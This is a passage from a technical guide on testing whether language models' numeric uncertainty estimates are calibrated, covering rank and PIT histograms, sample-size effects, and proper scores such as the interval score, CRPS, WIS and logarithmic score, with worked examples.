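Using ranks also avoids the error of treating the answers as the complete distribution. With ten answers, that distribution gives no probability to values outside their range, but the true value falls outside it 2 times in 11 (18%), even if the answers come from exactly the right distribution. Resin and colleagues show that such a distribution fails the PIT check for a continuous outcome. An evaluator could easily mistake this effect of the small sample for overconfidence by the model.

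Language models often repeat an answer. If the true value equals N of a model's answers, it could take any of N + 1 ranks, and the evaluator chooses one at random. If all the answers to each question are identical and wrong, the true value always ranks lowest or highest, so over many questions the histogram has bars only at its two ends.

Choosing a suitable number of answers makes it easier to divide the possible ranks into equal bins. *Testing uniformity*, a page in the manual for the statistics program Stan, uses 999 draws and 20 bins, so each bin covers 50 of the 1,000 possible ranks. For a language model, 99 answers give 100 possible ranks, which divide into ten equal bins. One more answer would give 101 ranks, which can't be grouped evenly because 101 is prime.

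A rank histogram measures the spread of the answers to each question, not their spread across questions. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues used simulations to show that an ensemble whose members vary over time as much as the weather does can still have a U-shaped histogram if the members are too closely correlated with each other. An earlier version of the paper recommended giving up rank histograms for this reason, but they withdrew the recommendation because the histogram correctly measures the spread on each occasion. Similarly, a language model's population figures may vary as much as the true ones across a list of countries, while its repeated answers for any one country agree too closely.

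### A few stated quantiles

If a model gives only some quantiles, the evaluator can count how many true values fall between adjacent quantiles, below the lowest and above the highest. Quantiles at 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 make six bins, which should hold 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the true values. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution within each bin.

A set of quantiles allows only a coarser test than the full CDF. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe such a set as a partial disclosure of the CDF, which gives only upper and lower limits for each PIT value. In the earlier home-price example, $450,000 lies between the median and the 0.75 quantile, so its PIT is between 0.5 and 0.75.

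The true value sometimes equals a stated quantile, because models and reference books both often give round numbers. Counting all these ties as below the quantile, or all as above it, would distort the result, so a fair check computes the share of true values both ways. For a calibrated model, no more than 75% of true values should be strictly below the 0.75 quantile, and at least 75% should be at or below it, apart from chance variation.

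### A worked example

Suppose a model states the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles for 200 questions. If it is calibrated, about 50 true values should fall in each quarter of its distributions. (Renda and colleagues sort the answers in OPENESTIMATE into quarters in this way.) The invented counts are:

| | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
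| Observed | 78 | 34 | 30 | 58 |
| Difference | +28 | −16 | −20 | +8 |

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

(28² + 16² + 20² + 8²) / 50 = 1,504 / 50 = 30.1.

With four bins, the test has three degrees of freedom, because the last count follows from the other three. For a calibrated model, the chi-squared statistic would exceed 7.8 in only 5% of tests and would reach 30.1 in about one in 750,000.

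The counts, unlike the total, show how the model is miscalibrated. Only 64 true values, or 32%, are inside the central 50% intervals, so the model is overconfident. Also, 112 true values are below the predicted median and 88 are above it, which suggests that the model overestimates.

The evidence for overconfidence is stronger than the evidence for overestimation. R Documentation's *Statistical tests for rank histograms* describes a method by Jolliffe and Primo that separates the part of the statistic due to a slope from the part due to a U shape or hump. Here the slope contributes 4.1 and the U shape 25.9, each with one degree of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 3.8. The overconfidence is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but the overestimation only just passes the threshold. A simple count of true values below the median would not pass a 5% threshold, because chance alone would produce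 a split at least as uneven as 112 to 88 about one time in ten.

### How many questions are enough

If the questions are unrelated and the true coverage is p, the standard error of the coverage measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true coverage of 90%, this is 2.1 percentage points with 200 questions and 0.9 points with 1,000. Measured coverage will usually be within two standard errors of the true coverage, so 90% intervals that cover 87% of 200 answers are compatible with perfect calibration. Distinguishing a true coverage of 87% from 90% with a probability of 80% takes about 850 questions.

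Overconfidence is easier to detect at some levels than at others. In the earlier table, the model with a standard deviation of 3/4 has a coverage of 78% at the 90% level and 39% at the 50% level, so both fall short by about 11 or 12 points. With 200 questions, that is about three standard errors at the 50% level, where the standard error is 3.5 points, but more than five at the 90% level.

Dividing the questions into groups leaves few in each. If the 200 questions cover five subjects equally, the standard error of the coverage for each subject is 4.7 points. Even with all 200 questions, a histogram with 20 bins has an expected count of only ten per bar, and bars of 5 or 15 would not be unusual. With 100,000 questions, however, a test will reject a model for deviations too small to matter, so the size of the deviation is more informative than the result of the test.

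These figures understate the error when misses on different questions share a cause. Suppose the 200 questions cover 20 countries, with ten questions each, and misses for the same country have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the measured coverage is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be if misses were independent. The standard error rises from 2.1 points to 4.1, and the 200 questions provide as much information as 54 unrelated ones. Similarly, asking a model the same 100 questions ten times doesn't produce 1,000 independent tests.

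Related questions can also create a false pattern. Marzban and colleagues simulated 1,000 forecasts in which each day's values had a correlation of 0.7 with the previous day's. In one extreme run, the rank histogram had a clear slope even though the forecasts and observations came from the same distribution. Taken together, 20 runs were consistent with a flat histogram. Real weather can't be rerun, so they estimated the chance variation in real data by resampling whole seasons instead of single days. An evaluator of language models can similarly resample questions in whole groups, by country or event.

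The outcomes of forecasting questions arrive over months, and an evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops when they seem bad enough will reject a calibrated model far more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Arnold and colleagues solve this with *e-values*, which are nonnegative numbers with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. The evaluator multiplies the e-values as results come in and rejects calibration if the product reaches 20. If the model is calibrated, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, so the evaluator can check after every result and stop at any time.

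To test for overconfidence, for example, the evaluator could multiply a running product by 1.4 whenever the true value falls in the lowest or highest quarter of the predicted distribution and by 0.6 whenever it falls in the middle half. These multipliers average 1 for a calibrated model. In the worked example, 136 true values were in the outer quarters and 64 in the middle half, so the product would end at about 470,000. The evaluator must choose each bet before seeing the result, because a bet chosen to fit the known counts would not be evidence of miscalibration.

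### Flat histograms from bad forecasts

A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for correct distributions. A forecaster who always states the long-run distribution of outcomes also gets a flat histogram, by the same proof as before, because that distribution is correct for someone who knows nothing about the particular day.

Hamill's forecaster with the three students has an almost flat PIT histogram. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the share of PIT values below any level p differs from p by at most 0.32 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of the largest such gap, would need roughly 180,000 questions to detect it.

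They also describe an "unfocused" forecaster whose histogram is exactly flat although every forecast is wrong. This forecaster states an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. To detect such cases, they propose comparing the average of all the predictive CDFs with the distribution of the outcomes. If a forecaster gives an average probability of 30% to winds above 10 metres per second, such winds should occur 30% of the time. This comparison detects the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster, but not the one who always states the long-run distribution. It also requires questions about the same kind of quantity, since a single threshold for populations and prices would be meaningless.

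Mixing subjects is probably the most likely way to get a misleadingly flat histogram for a language model. Suppose a model's standard deviations are 0.82 times the correct size on history questions and 1.41 times the correct size on geography questions. Its 90% intervals contain 82% of the true values in history and 98% in geography, so they contain 90% in an equal mixture of the two. Its 50% intervals contain 42% and 66%, or 54% together, and 200 questions are too few to distinguish that from 50%. Errors can also cancel over time. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year, which makes the histogram for the full year close to flat.

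### Calibration given the forecast

Conditional calibration, extended from yes/no probabilities to whole distributions, is a stronger requirement that rules out many of these cases. On the occasions when the model states a particular distribution F, the true values should themselves follow F. Tsyplakov named this property *auto-calibration*, and *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) writes it as

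P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove that auto-calibration implies both a uniform PIT and agreement between the average forecast and the distribution of outcomes. They also prove that these two properties together don't imply auto-calibration. In their counterexample there are three possible outcomes, and the forecaster states each of three distributions equally often:

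| Stated chance of low, middle, high | Actual frequency of low, middle, high |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each of the three outcomes has an average stated chance of one third and happens one third of the time, and the randomised PIT is uniform. Yet the middle outcome happens 80% of the time when the forecaster gives it a 50% chance, which can be found by collecting those forecasts.

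With real numbers, it is usually impossible to collect answers that share a stated distribution, because a model rarely states exactly the same one twice. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration in this setting "very difficult, if not impossible, to check". An evaluator can instead group the answers by one feature of the stated distribution, such as the interval's width relative to the median. The narrow half and the wide half should then both have the nominal coverage. If a model varies its widths at random, the narrow intervals will tend to have too many misses and the wide ones too few.

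Calibration within such groups should be checked with coverage or PIT values, not with the spread of the true values. Gneiting and Resin show that even a perfect forecaster can fail a comparison of spreads. In the simulation with the two forecasters, the one who knows each day's mean always states a variance of 1, but the outcomes over all days have a variance of 2 because the mean changes from day to day.

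Grouping by subject goes further than auto-calibration because it uses information about the question as well as the stated distribution. If a model gives the same distribution for a history question and a geography question, auto-calibration only requires that distribution to be right on average over the two subjects.

Even a forecaster who always states the long-run distribution is auto-calibrated, because all its forecasts form one group, in which the outcomes follow the stated distribution exactly. The width of its intervals does distinguish it from a more informative forecaster. For methods that produce only samples, *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) recommends reporting coverage, interval length, PIT calibration and the CRPS together.

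## Scoring distributions with the interval score and CRPS

Coverage alone is a poor measure of interval quality, since a model can reach 90% coverage by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one. Reporting average width too helps, but doesn't determine how much extra width a gain in coverage justifies. A proper scoring rule sets that trade-off without rewarding dishonest reports. All scores in this section are penalties, so lower is better, though some papers reverse the sign.

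### Pinball loss

The *pinball loss* scores a single quantile. If a model states q as the quantile at level τ and the true value is y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q.

For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the true value exceeds the stated value q, and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls below q. If a model states 120, the loss is 9 when the true value is 130 and 1 when it is 110. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

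To see why the true quantile minimises the expected loss, let F be the CDF of the quantity and raise q by a small amount d. With probability F(q), the true value is below q and the loss rises by (1 − τ)d. With probability 1 − F(q), it is above q and the loss falls by τd. The expected change is

d × [(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q))] = d × (F(q) − τ).

As q increases, the expected loss falls while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above τ. It is therefore smallest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile.

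*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves more generally that the loss remains proper if the evaluator first applies the same increasing function, such as a logarithm, to both q and y.

### The interval score

A central interval with nominal level 1 − α has the α/2 quantile as its lower bound l and the 1 − α/2 quantile as its upper bound u. If the true value is inside, the pinball losses of the two bounds are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) wherever y lies. If the true value is above u, the sum is larger by y − u. Multiplying by 2/α gives the *interval score*:

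(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,
(u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u,
(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of width adds 1 to the score and each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 20. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 130, the interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, and the interval from 60 to 140 scores 80. If the true value is 110, the narrower interval scores 40 and the wider one still scores 80. The wider interval scores better only when the true value is below 78 or above 122.

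Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). In 1995, Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals and remarked that they saw no obvious way to game it, as expected for a proper score.

The penalty must grow with the size of the miss. Suppose an evaluator instead used a score, where lower is better, that adds 0.01 per unit of width and subtracts 1 whenever the interval contains the true value. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the correct 90% interval is 33 units wide and has an expected score of 0.33 − 0.90 = −0.57. With a standard deviation of 100, the width is 329 and the expected score is +2.39, which is worse than the 0 scored by an interval of zero width. A forecaster would therefore score better by claiming certainty on the questions it knows least about. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a similar paradox,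 due to Berger, and recommend the interval score as the remedy.

They also ran a simulation in which the interval with the smallest average width is not the best. Each value in a series affects how predictable the next one is, and three methods gave 95% intervals for 100,000 values:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interval given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
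| Same long-run interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method with the smallest average width achieves it by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict. Neither coverage nor average width would count against this method, but the interval score ranks the correct interval first.

The interval score assumes a central interval. For a skewed quantity such as income, the shortest 90% interval leaves more than 5% of the probability above it and less than 5% below. This interval is a valid answer to a prompt that asks only for "a 90% interval", but its expected score is worse than that of the central interval. Asking for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles avoids this problem.

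### The CRPS and three ways to read it

As *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) puts the difference, the interval score uses only two quantile levels, while the continuous ranked probability score, or *CRPS*, uses all of them. For a predictive CDF F and a true value y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is a step that equals 0 below the true value and 1 from there on. The integral covers all values of x. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the score to Matheson and Winkler (1976).

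At any threshold x, the integrand is the Brier penalty for the yes/no question of whether the quantity is at most x. The model's probability for "yes" is F(x), and the step is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds. Scoring at one threshold instead of all of them can change the conclusion. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) scored the same forecasts both ways, and the relation between language models' general ability and their accuracy changed sign.

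This reading also shows why the CRPS is proper. If the quantity really has the CDF G, the answer at threshold x is "yes" with probability G(x), and the expected penalty there is

(1 − F)²G + F²(1 − G) = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

The forecaster cannot change G(1 − G), and (F − G)² is zero only where F(x) = G(x), so the expected CRPS is lowest when the stated distribution is the true one. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, call the integral of (F − G)² the divergence and the integral of G(1 − G) the entropy, which is the expected score of a perfect forecast.

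The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. Below the true value y, it integrates F(x)², which is itself the integral of 2τ from 0 to F(x). So a level τ with quantile q below y contributes 2τ at every x from q to y, or 2τ(y − q) in total, which is twice its pinball loss. The same argument applies above y, with 1 − τ in place of τ.

A third formula needs no CDF:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

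where X and X′ are independent draws from F and E is the average over such draws. It follows from the fact that the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. A threshold x below y separates X from y with probability F(x), and a threshold above y does so with probability 1 − F(x). Any threshold separates X from X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half of this leaves F² below the true value and (1 − F)² above it, as in the definition.

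The average distance to the truth alone would reward a model for always giving its median with complete certainty. The CRPS therefore subtracts half the average distance between draws, which gives credit for spread. If a model gives a single figure, X and X′ are always equal, so the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity, and an evaluator can use it to compare a model that states distributions with one that gives only point estimates.

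For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution. Take two distributions with a mean of 100. If the true value is 120, a standard deviation of 10 scores 14.5 and a standard deviation of 20 scores 12.0. If the true value is exactly 100, they score 2.3 and 4.7. Even a perfectly centred forecast pays something for its width. When the stated distribution is correct, the average CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

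### Scoring a few sampled answers

For a sampled distribution, an evaluator can replace the averages in the third formula with averages over the M answers x₁, …, x_M. The ordinary estimator is

(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2M²) × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum covers all M² ordered pairs. These include M comparisons of an answer with itself, which are always zero and make the answers look closer together than independent draws from the model would be. The *fair* estimator leaves them out and divides by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M².

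Suppose a model's three answers are 90, 100 and 110 and the true value is 105. The average distance to the truth is (15 + 5 + 5)/3 = 8.3. The distances between answers are 10, 10 and 20, which add up to 80 when each pair is counted twice. The ordinary CRPS estimate is 8.3 − 80/18 = 3.9, and the fair one is 8.3 − 80/12 = 1.7.

Small examples like this are useful for testing software because some published formulas contain mistakes. The formula in Dombry and Zaoui counts each pair once but still halves the sum, which would give 6.1 here. In *Swift* (Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi, 2025), the printed second term compares the samples with the true value instead of with each other.

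The ordinary estimator gives the exact CRPS of a distribution that assigns a probability of 1/M to each of the M answers. The fair estimator estimates the CRPS of the distribution from which the answers came. If that distribution is normal and correct, the ordinary estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/M on average, which is 33% with three answers, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred. An evaluator who used the ordinary estimator to compare five sampled answers with a stated distribution would make the sampled distribution score about 20% worse than it should.

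The ordinary estimator also favours distributions that are too narrow. For a correctly centred normal distribution, the estimator's expected value with three answers is lowest when the standard deviation is 53% of the correct size. This figure rises to 83% with ten answers and 98% with a hundred. An evaluator who used this estimator with few answers per question to choose the sampling temperature would therefore set it too low.

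Fair estimates are correct on average but can be misleading on a single question. With two answers, the estimate is zero whenever the true value lies between them, even if they are 0 and 1,000. It becomes informative only when averaged over many questions. Stock and colleagues' weather model, Swift, uses two samples per forecast in this way. If all the answers are identical, both estimators give the absolute error. With a single answer, the fair estimator is undefined.

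### The weighted interval score

A list of stated quantiles is neither a sample nor a complete CDF, so Merrill and colleagues joined five quantiles with straight lines to calculate the CRPS. Epidemiologists usually avoid this interpolation by using the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which is twice the average pinball loss over the stated quantiles. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes its use for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States. Teams submitted 23 quantiles, made up of a median and the endpoints of 11 central intervals.

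The earlier example of an average home price had five quantiles. If the true average turns out to be $560,000, the calculation in thousands of dollars is:

| Level | Stated quantile | Twice the pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 280 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 350 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 420 | 140 |
| 0.75 | 520 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 680 | 12 |
| Average | | 69 |

The WIS is $69,000, compared with an absolute error of $140,000 for the median alone. The score gets its name from an equivalent formula that combines the interval scores of K central intervals with the error of the median m:

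WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of the interval with nominal level 1 − αₖ. This version separates the contribution of the widths from the penalties for predicting too high or too low. In the example, the widths contribute $25,000 and underprediction contributes $44,000.

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that the WIS converges to the CRPS as the number of intervals grows. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the two scores for 26 influenza models with 23 quantiles each. Five quantiles give a rougher approximation. In the example, joining the five quantiles with straight lines gives a CRPS of about $78,000, so an evaluator should not compare one model's WIS with another's CRPS.

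### Why a good CRPS does not show calibration

The CRPS and the interval score reward both calibration and sharpness, so a model can have a better score than another and be worse calibrated. They also differ in how strongly they react to miscalibration. The table gives average scores for a correctly centred normal forecast of a quantity whose standard deviation is really 1:

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval score (90%) | CRPS |
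|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 6.27 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 90% | 4.13 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.656 |

Halving the standard deviation makes the model severely overconfident, but it raises the CRPS by only 8%, compared with 52% for the interval score. A model this overconfident could easily offset the 8% increase in CRPS by being slightly better informed.

Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts from two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, for the 2016/17 US influenza season. KCDE had the better average WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. But its 80% intervals contained every observed value, while SARIMA's contained 88%, much closer to the nominal level.

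Conversely, correcting the calibration may barely improve the score. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) adjusted the intervals of three AI weather models until their coverage was close to the nominal level, but the CRPS remained almost unchanged.

Choosing the width with the best CRPS does not guarantee calibration either. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. They used normal distributions centred on the average of the runs and multiplied the runs' standard deviation by a factor r. The CRPS was best at r = 1.62, but the 50% intervals reached their nominal coverage only at r = 1.78 and the 90% intervals at r = 2.11. At r = 1.62, both sets of intervals were therefore too narrow. A proper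 score guarantees that the correct distribution is best, but no value of r made these distributions correct, so optimizing the CRPS could only find the best-scoring of the incorrect distributions.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of miscalibration by decomposing the average CRPS. Let G be the distribution that the outcomes actually follow on the occasions when the model states F, and let H be the distribution of all outcomes together. Then

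average CRPS = average of ∫(F − G)² dx − average of ∫(G − H)² dx + ∫H(1 − H) dx.

These terms are *miscalibration* (which meteorologists call reliability), *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Resolution measures how well the model's distributions separate occasions with different outcomes. The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who always states the long-run distribution, so it depends only on the outcomes.

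The formula follows from the expected penalty at one threshold, (F − G)² + G(1 − G). H is the average of G over all occasions, so the average of G(1 − G) is H(1 − H) minus the average of (G − H)², the variance of G. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) credits the decomposition of the CRPS to Hersbach (2000) and notes that every proper score has a similar decomposition.

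In the earlier simulation, each day's outcome varies with a variance of 1 around a mean that itself has a variance of 1. The decomposition for three forecasters is:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the day's mean, states the correct spread | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Knows the day's mean, states half the correct spread | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.610 |
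| Always states the long-run distribution | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

The overconfident forecaster has a much better CRPS than the perfectly calibrated one that has no information about the day, because its resolution improves the score far more than its miscalibration worsens it.

The decomposition is harder to apply to language models. A model rarely produces the same distribution twice, so the evaluator has to group similar ones, and the result depends on the grouping. If the groups are small, chance differences between F and the observed outcomes also count as miscalibration. The long-run distribution H makes sense only for questions about the same kind of quantity. For a mixed set of questions, reporting coverage or a PIT histogram next to the CRPS is simpler.

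Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster incurs penalties in the WIS, since one in ten of its 90% intervals should miss. In the normal example with a standard deviation of 1, penalties for misses contribute 0.84 to the correct forecast's average interval score of 4.13. The penalties therefore can't substitute for the miscalibration term, although Bracher and colleagues describe them as representing calibration.

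### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score* is −ln f(y), where f is the density of the stated distribution. For whole-number outcomes, the probability of the true value replaces the density. Good proposed the score in 1952. It is proper, like the CRPS, but it is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the density at the true value. A model therefore gets no credit for putting probability near that value.

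The logarithmic score also punishes thin tails much more. For the two normal distributions with a mean of 100, the scores are:

| True value | CRPS, SD 10 | CRPS, SD 20 | Logarithmic score, SD 10 | Logarithmic score, SD 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 120 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 15.7 | 7.0 |

Far from the centre, the CRPS grows in proportion to the distance, and the logarithmic score of a normal distribution grows with the square of the distance. For an outcome of 150, the narrower distribution's CRPS is only 14% worse, but its density is almost 6,000 times lower. If a model's distribution has zero density at the outcome, its logarithmic score is infinite, but its CRPS is finite.

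A few extreme cases can therefore determine the average. In Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts, the best factor was 2.41 under the logarithmic score but 1.62 under the CRPS. The five runs sometimes almost agreed, and only a large factor kept the distributions from being far too narrow. Among the influenza models, Bracher and colleagues found two with comparatively good CRPS and WIS values but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores, because their tails were too light. The organisers of that forecasting challenge had limited the effect of such cases by cutting the logarithmic score off at a fixed value, but this made the score improper.

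The scores can also disagree about which of two forecasts is better. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 with one that has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 26.8. If the outcome is 190, far above both, the logarithmic score slightly favours the forecast centred on 60, because its heavier tail gives 190 a higher probability. The WIS favours the forecast centred on 80, with 88.9 against 105.3. (These are the values in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced slightly different ones.)

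The argument for the WIS is stronger if the forecasts are for hospital beds. A planner who prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have 128 beds under the forecast centred on 80 and 118 under the other. Bernardo argued in 1979 that someone judging a scientist's conclusions should look only at the probability near the true value, which supports a local score. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate if a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

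Practical obstacles often determine the choice of score for language models. Neither a list of quantiles nor a set of sampled answers provides a density. An evaluator can interpolate between quantiles, but the score for an outcome beyond the outermost ones depends entirely on an assumption about the tail. Bracher and colleagues point out that this affects even a perfect forecaster, because with weekly 98% intervals for more than 50 US states and territories, about one outcome a week will fall outside its interval.

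When outcomes are rounded, a forecaster can improve its logarithmic score without limit by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on the rounded values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005. Assigning probabilities to whole rounding intervals, or using token probabilities to calculate the probability of each complete answer, removes the incentive.

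### Questions on different scales

The CRPS and the interval score are in the units of the quantity, so an average over different questions can be meaningless. An error of 100,000 people in a city's population would outweigh any plausible error in an inflation rate. Even when the units are the same, large quantities dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defend this for epidemics, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a more serious failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. But when testing a model's knowledge, there is usually no reason to give a question about China more weight than one about Malta.

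One solution is to take logarithms of the stated quantiles and the true value before scoring. The *mean log interval score*, or MLIS, which Qin and Andriushchenko use in QuantSightBench, is the interval score on this scale, averaged over all questions. For one question it is

ln(u/l) + (2/α) ln(l/y) if y < l,
ln(u/l) if l ≤ y ≤ u,
ln(u/l) + (2/α) ln(y/u) if y > u.

If the true value is 130, the 90% interval from 80 to 120 scores 0.41 + 20 × 0.08 = 2.0, and the interval from 60 to 140 scores 0.85. Multiplying all the numbers by a million would not change the scores. The MLIS is also proper, because the logarithm of a variable's quantile is the same quantile of the variable's logarithm.

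*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case for the CRPS and the WIS. On the log scale, these scores measure relative error. Predicting half the true value is then as bad as predicting double, whereas on the ordinary scale predicting double is twice as bad. This can change which forecast scores better. If the true value is 100, an estimate of 50 has a smaller absolute error than an estimate of 160 but a larger logarithmic error (0.69 against 0.47). When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on the log scale, the ranking of the models changed. The new scores penalized models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing the downturn after a peak.

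Logarithms don't suit every quantity. The ratio of two dates has no useful meaning, and a log scale would penalize answering 1900 instead of 1950 less than it would a 3% error in a population. Unit mistakes also still incur large penalties. If a model's 90% interval is a thousand times too low, the miss adds about 138 to that question's score, so ten such mistakes in 1,000 questions raise the MLIS by about 1.4.

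Zero and negative values have no logarithm. If a model's interval for the number of deaths in an accident starts at 0, its score is infinite, even if the interval contains the true value. Bosse and colleagues use ln(x + 1) for counts, which solves this problem but makes the score depend on the units. After the transformation, the difference between 3% and 6% is 0.56 if the model answers in percent and 0.03 if it answers in proportions. Adding 1 doesn't help for quantities that can be well below zero, such as profits. Any strictly increasing function defined for such values would keep the score proper, but the evaluator would have to justify the choice.

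Another approach is to divide each question's score by a baseline. If the baseline is a positive number fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation of past values, the score remains proper, because a constant factor doesn't change which report has the lowest expected penalty. This also works when the quantity being predicted is zero or negative. Merrill and colleagues divided by the scale of the series when they pooled episodes of hyperinflation. The ranking of models may depend on the baseline, since questions with small baselines get large weights.

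Dividing the score by the true value, however, makes it improper, because the weight then depends on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that a quantity will be 100 with 80% probability and 10 otherwise. If it reports 100, its expected relative error is 0.2 × 90/10 = 1.8. If it reports 10, the expected error is 0.8 × 90/100 = 0.72. The forecaster therefore expects a better score from reporting the value it considers less likely.

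The baseline can also be the score of a simple reference forecast, such as last year's value. A *skill score* is usually 1 − S/S_ref, where S and S_ref are the average scores of the model and the reference on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, because the reference's score also depends on the outcomes. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from dishonest reports becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

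Dividing a model's average score by the reference's average score leaves the ranking of models unchanged, because the divisor is the same for all of them, but large quantities can still dominate either average. Dividing question by question prevents this, but it gives enormous weight to questions on which the reference was almost right, and the ratio is undefined where the reference was exactly right.

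Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, propose dividing by the spread of the stated distribution itself. Division alone would reward a model for inflating the spread, so their *scaled CRPS* adds a logarithmic term to offset this. As a penalty, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The score is proper, and changing the units adds the same amount to every model's score, so the differences between models stay the same. The formula uses only distances, so it also works with zero and negative values. It fails when all of a model's sampled answers are identical, because the spread is then zero. Bosse and colleagues object that the score does not measure relative error and is harder to interpret than the CRPS.

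| Method | Proper? | What dominates the ranking | Zero and negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | Yes | Questions with large numbers | No difficulty |
| Logarithms | Yes, for positive quantities | Large relative errors | Undefined |
| ln(x + 1) | Yes, for values above −1 | Relative errors in large values, absolute errors in small ones | Zero allowed, but the score depends on the units |
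| Division by a constant fixed in advance | Yes | Questions with a small constant | No difficulty |
| Division by the true value | No | Overestimates of small values | Undefined at zero |
| Division by a reference forecast's score, question by question | Generally not | Questions the reference almost got right | No difficulty unless the reference is exactly right |
| Scaled CRPS | Yes | Errors that are large relative to the stated spread | No difficulty unless the spread is zero |

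## Tests on factual quantities and rough estimates

An evaluator can check answers about known quantities immediately and collect hundreds of results in a day. But those quantities may be in the model's training data. A model that has memorized a city's population has no uncertainty to express, so such questions are a poor test of its calibration when it has to estimate. Evaluators have looked for quantities that few people have written down, or that remain uncertain even to someone who knows all the published figures.

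### Coverage that ignores the requested level

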